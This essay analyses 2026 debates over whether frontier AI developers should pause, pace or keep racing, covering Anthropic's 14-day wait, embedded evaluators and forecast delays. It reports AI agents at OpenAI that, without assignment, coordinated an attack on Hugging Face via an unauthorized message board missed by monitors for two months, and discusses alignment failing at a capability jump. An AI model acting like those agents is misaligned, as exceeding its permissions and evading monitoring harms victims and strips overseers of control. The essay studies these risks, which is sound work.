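Mowshowitz titles a section of his reply to Alexander "Building a Thing That Might Kill Everyone is Deontologically Evil." He says he is not a deontologist himself, but that the description seems right. Taken as an absolute rule, it requires a developer to stop even if it is certain that nobody will follow and that its absence will make things worse. Many people will find that hard to accept when everyone's life is at stake. Mowshowitz also puts the point less strictly, saying that anyone who keeps building such a thing needs "a damn good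 reason". On this version, "others would do it anyway" might be good enough, but the developer has to show that it is true and that its own participation helps.

One objection to racing lies between these two. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks what happens if everyone reasons as Plan C's supporters do. They think that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the responsible ones, so they should get there first, but others can say the same. Vitalik compares Plan C with cruder calls for America to win the race and concludes that the two are nearly the same in practice. Alexander argued in earlier essays that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Vitalik accuses him of abandoning this principle, since racing works equally well for both groups.

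This objection is useful even to someone who cares only about consequences. Each developer estimates the harm from its own departure by assuming that it is more careful than the companies it would leave behind, and they can't all be right. A developer that knows its rivals assume the same about themselves should trust its own estimate less. When the gap is small, the threshold depends almost entirely on that estimate.

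Alexander replied that he, too, wants bargains in which everybody gains (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. But if both fail, he doesn't see why the better side should surrender. He says war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but doesn't want one country to do so while its enemies keep theirs. He grants that these comparisons are imperfect.

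Pace offers different analogies. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are raising an army to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises a second army to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second army or arrest its members too. In another, a social media site is so addictive that it is killing its users. A rival company builds an equally deadly site and plans to make it safe once everyone has joined.

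The two sets of comparisons differ in how dangerous it would be for the better side to win. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't threaten to kill everybody, so Ukraine would lose a great deal by surrendering. The second social media site kills people just as the first does, so much less depends on which of them wins. If a sudden jump would defeat every developer's methods, Pace's social media comparison is closer to the case of AI. But his Mexican example is less fair to Alexander, because it includes a government that can stop both armies, and Alexander is asking what to do when no such authority exists.

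### What would make Anthropic stop

*Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023, describes what the company would do if alignment turned out to be intractable and nobody could control AI systems much more capable than people. Anthropic would collect evidence that safety methods couldn't prevent a catastrophe, and would warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. If alignment looked almost intractable, the world might instead halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

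Anthropic added that the signs of such a scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the company should assume it could be in one unless it had enough evidence otherwise. This is close to Soares's warning about good behaviour before a jump. But the essay committed Anthropic mainly to warning others and left unclear whether the company would stop first if they ignored the warning.

Amodei's November 2026 promise is more direct, since he says Anthropic itself would stop if it no longer believed that building AI safely was "possible". But someone can believe that safe AI is possible and also that the present race will probably end in disaster. Soares and Yudkowsky, who think alignment can be solved in the long run, hold roughly this view. Read literally, Amodei's condition would let Anthropic continue even if it came to agree with them.

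He presumably means that Anthropic can build AI safely with methods it can develop in time. That is a much better condition, but outsiders can't check it because it concerns what the company's leaders believe. An earlier commitment seems to have been more concrete. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. Outsiders could at least have argued about whether the company had failed to control those risks, for example after its models broke into real computer systems.

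The evidence that has persuaded other people to call for a pause hasn't persuaded Amodei to stop. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and many forecasters brought their dates for superintelligence forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. In 2022 Christiano found the sharp left turn, an idea from MIRI's Soares, too vague to use, and his case for a pause now rests on how fast AI is progressing and how unprepared people are.

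In his essay, published at the end of the same month, Amodei agreed that developers had to slow down but still called a pause undesirable, and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland suspects Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States would be enough, but he himself expects safe superintelligence to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Their disagreement is partly about how hard alignment is, and *if we came to believe differently* doesn't specify what result would settle it.

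Some experiments could change a reasonable developer's mind. One would check whether a model's alignment lasts through heavy training aimed only at its abilities. If the alignment wore off in model after model, and attempts to prevent this kept failing, that would be strong evidence against relying on it during a jump. The developer might also change its mind if methods for reading a model's activations revealed that good behaviour in tests was hiding other aims, or if automated researchers kept improving at problems with a clear score but made no progress on those people can't easily check.

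None of these results would prove that safe AI is impossible, so none would strictly meet Amodei's condition. If Soares is right, they might also all be reassuring until the jump. A developer that took Anthropic's 2023 assumption seriously would have to reverse the condition, naming the evidence it needs before it trains the next system and stopping if it doesn't get that evidence. It could also publish its estimates of the risk with and without its own participation, and how likely a halt would have to be for it to stop, so that its rivals would know its conditions.

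## What developers changed in 2026 and how to judge it

None of the leading developers stopped work in 2026, but Anthropic slowed some of its own, and senior staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined a call for the means to slow development. They took these steps even though nobody had found a technical method for keeping a system aligned through a sudden jump in capability.

### From an option to pause to a 14-day wait

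Anthropic was the first developer to act. In June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much of the company's research its own models now do. Anthropic wrote that the world would be better off with the ability to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. MIRI quoted that passage to its supporters and urged them to ask politicians for an international halt.

Anthropic did not offer to pause first. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the company said that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls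 this "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. They made the request because those tools did not exist and every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. MIRI's Off Switch also rests on the idea of building the tools before deciding whether to use them, but MIRI's researchers expect a long moratorium to follow, and the July signatories did not commit to one.

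Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that the companies therefore had to coordinate to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

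On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
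3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a milder agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading, because Trump had begun using "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

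None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The public may want more than the accord provides. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a poll from that month in which 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good.

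At the end of November, Amodei outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block a company from training a model, using it internally, or releasing it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

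Anthropic will try a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capabilities research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. The company had also delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that it mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

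OpenAI's position is less clear. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu notes that OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent on the same day as the accord, and that *The New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings.

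The evidence about Google DeepMind is mostly signatures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the accord. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety and alignment, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In a personal comment there, the Google researcher Stephanie Chan named Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as one of the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. An outsider can't tell from any of this what Google DeepMind would do differently in its next training run.

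### What moved them

One of the two reasons Amodei gives for changing his mind is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI.

Anthropic reported in June that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from a few per cent in early 2025. It also reported results from a standard test in which each new model is asked to make a small AI training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

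People were still better at deciding which problems to work on, but that gap was narrowing too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. These results are more useful for measuring how quickly Claude is improving than for comparing it with Anthropic's researchers. They don't mean that Claude has better judgment, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor.

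Amodei's other reason is an incident at OpenAI in July. A large group of AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had assigned them that target. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of METR's staff and an outside contractor, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, say that hundreds of agents were involved and call the incident the most severe example of misalignment so far.

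The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also wants every frontier company to act as though the incident had happened to it, since similar but less severe ones had occurred across the industry.

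Both of these reasons differ from the sharp left turn. In Soares's argument, a system's alignment seems to hold until its capabilities jump, and then fails. The agents in July were already visibly misaligned, and Amodei fears that the same fault will do more harm as capabilities grow. His worry about recursive self-improvement is about speed, and would be justified even if progress were perfectly smooth. The July signatories came closest to Soares when they warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but they too were describing acceleration rather than a jump. MIRI's warnings may have influenced some of these people over the years, but the reasons they gave in public don't include its argument about a jump.

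The incident still gives both sides of that argument some evidence. The startup Mechanize expects a long period in which AI misbehaves without being able to kill everyone, and an attack that alarmed the industry but did little damage fits that expectation well. But the developers' plans also rely on monitors to catch harm when training fails. According to Leech and Fraser, the agents had been using their message board since May, on OpenAI's own infrastructure and in something close to English, and for two months the company repeatedly failed to detect or respond to the activity. If people can miss that much in messages they could have read, they can't count on noticing the subtler signs that might come before a jump.

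### Amodei's case for pacing instead of pausing

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. A developer who agrees has reason to spend longer on each model but no obvious reason to stop building them.

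Amodei also has personal reasons to worry about delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he has survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that a long halt would therefore lead to many deaths. He argues that if the companies slow down together, they can get time for alignment research without giving up their commercial position or America's lead. In the November essay, he adds that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly.

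This is a good case for pacing if the main problem is a shortage of time, with researchers finding faults faster than they can fix them. It is weaker against a sudden jump, because a delay adds time between models without making the step from one to the next any smaller. Pacing therefore still relies on the premise that progress is continuous. Companies might do more by agreeing to limit how far each new model goes beyond the last, and to test every model before training its successor. Even that would fail if a small increase in training could produce a large jump in ability, as Soares expects.

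Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, meaning that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz grants that this is largely true of today's systems, where safeguards solve most problems in practice. But he objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He objects much less to the proposed law. He strongly agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter rules, and that a company that follows the law should still have to pay for the harm its carelessness causes.

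### How much time the measures would gain

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports most of what Amodei proposes but thinks it is far from enough. He doesn't think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping with research. A long enough slowdown would outlast America's lead over China, so he thinks it probably requires a deal between the two countries. International coordination is one of Amodei's three steps, but he said little about it in November.

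Lifland also used his group's forecasting model to estimate how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities. The table gives the middle of a wide range of outcomes for each.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic is trying it alone | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait | Amodei proposes it as law | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months |
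| Six-week delay to one training run | Anthropic has done it | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The estimates for the two waits assume that both waits stay in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he acknowledges is generous.

The estimate that the six-week delay gained the world less than a week looks surprisingly low, and Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger. But Anthropic delayed only a training run and continued its research in the meantime. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei is describing how much of its lead Anthropic gives up, and Lifland is describing how much time everyone else gains.

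A waiting period works differently, because it applies to each generation of models. If a model has to wait 14 days before it can help build its successor, AI can't go through more than about 26 generations in a year, however fast it works. With a 60-day wait the maximum is six, and with a 90-day wait it is four. So a fixed wait makes little difference while each generation takes months to build, but a large difference if AI could otherwise build its successor in a week.

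Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is much harsher than Lifland. In September he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and accused Amodei of proposing to slow to 50 when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have written 85 instead of 50. If people lose control after six more generations of Claude, six waits of 14 days would give humanity only 84 extra days, and he suspects that six is too high.

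By the same arithmetic, the 60–90 day wait would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. But Häggström assumes that nothing progresses during a wait. Researchers could keep working with the previous model, and Lifland estimates that the longer wait would add only a few months.

Häggström objects most to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. Amodei could answer that a company with a small lead would lose it by waiting 60 days after each model, and that less careful rivals would then set the pace. Whether that answer is good enough depends on how much safer the world is with Anthropic in front, which is as uncertain here as it is for a complete stop. Lifland thinks the 14 days will give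 Anthropic some practice at waiting, an advantage that Häggström's sum leaves out.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about what form stronger limits should take. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, but that the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over which models are dangerous. The possibility of a sudden jump is a further reason to favor a cap, because a cap works without anyone having to recognize the danger first.

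### Four questions to ask about any change of course

A measure can be worth adopting and still leave the charge unanswered. To find out whether it helps with a sudden jump, a reader can ask:

1. Does it still assume that capabilities will rise gradually?
2. What observation would make the developer stop?
3. Who outside the company checks?
4. Would the check come before the jump or after it?

**The 14-day wait** begins when training ends, so it comes too late for a jump in capabilities within a single training run. By then, the more capable system is already on Anthropic's computers. Anyone who relies on the wait to handle such a jump is still assuming gradual progress. The wait restricts only one use of the model, research on the capabilities of later models, so it could slow a jump that builds up over several generations, each designed by the one before.

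The commitment sets a waiting period but names no observation that would trigger a stop. On the fifteenth day, Anthropic may start using the model for capabilities research, whatever the company has learned by then. It would presumably hold back a model that had done something alarming, but it hasn't said what would count. The commitment would be stronger if the wait lasted at least 14 days and ended only when the model had passed particular tests.

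Anthropic could use the two weeks to have the new model do alignment research, which its commitment allows. In April it gave a group of Claude agents a well-known problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was for the stronger model to do as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, though Anthropic says the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Using the newest model this way makes sense only if people can trust its work, and they would have the least reason to trust it in the first two weeks after a jump.

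Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier and so have to wait. Outsiders could confirm that it was keeping its promise only if they could see what its researchers were doing with the model, which the company's other main commitment could allow.

**Embedded evaluators** would do better on most of the four questions. Amodei describes them as verifying that a company follows its own safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess both how it trains models and the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators.

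Their independence addresses a weakness in developers' reports on their own models. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. METR's investigators published their findings on the July incident on 26 August, more than a month after the attack. An evaluator who had been working inside OpenAI since the spring might have found the agents' message board while the agents were still only talking.

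Evaluators can examine a training run in progress, so they could check the model before a jump. Their presence doesn't require anyone to assume that progress will be gradual, but their tests may depend on that assumption. If they use tests designed for earlier models, and a system behaves well until its capabilities jump, they will report good behaviour, just as the company's own staff would. They would learn more by examining copies of the unfinished model at intervals to see whether its alignment was weakening as its abilities grew.

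Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Under Anthropic's voluntary commitment, they can observe and report, but Anthropic has named no finding that would oblige it to stop a training run. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a run, through a process that Congress has yet to write. Until Congress does, an evaluator who saw a model's alignment failing halfway through training could warn the company, which would decide whether to continue.
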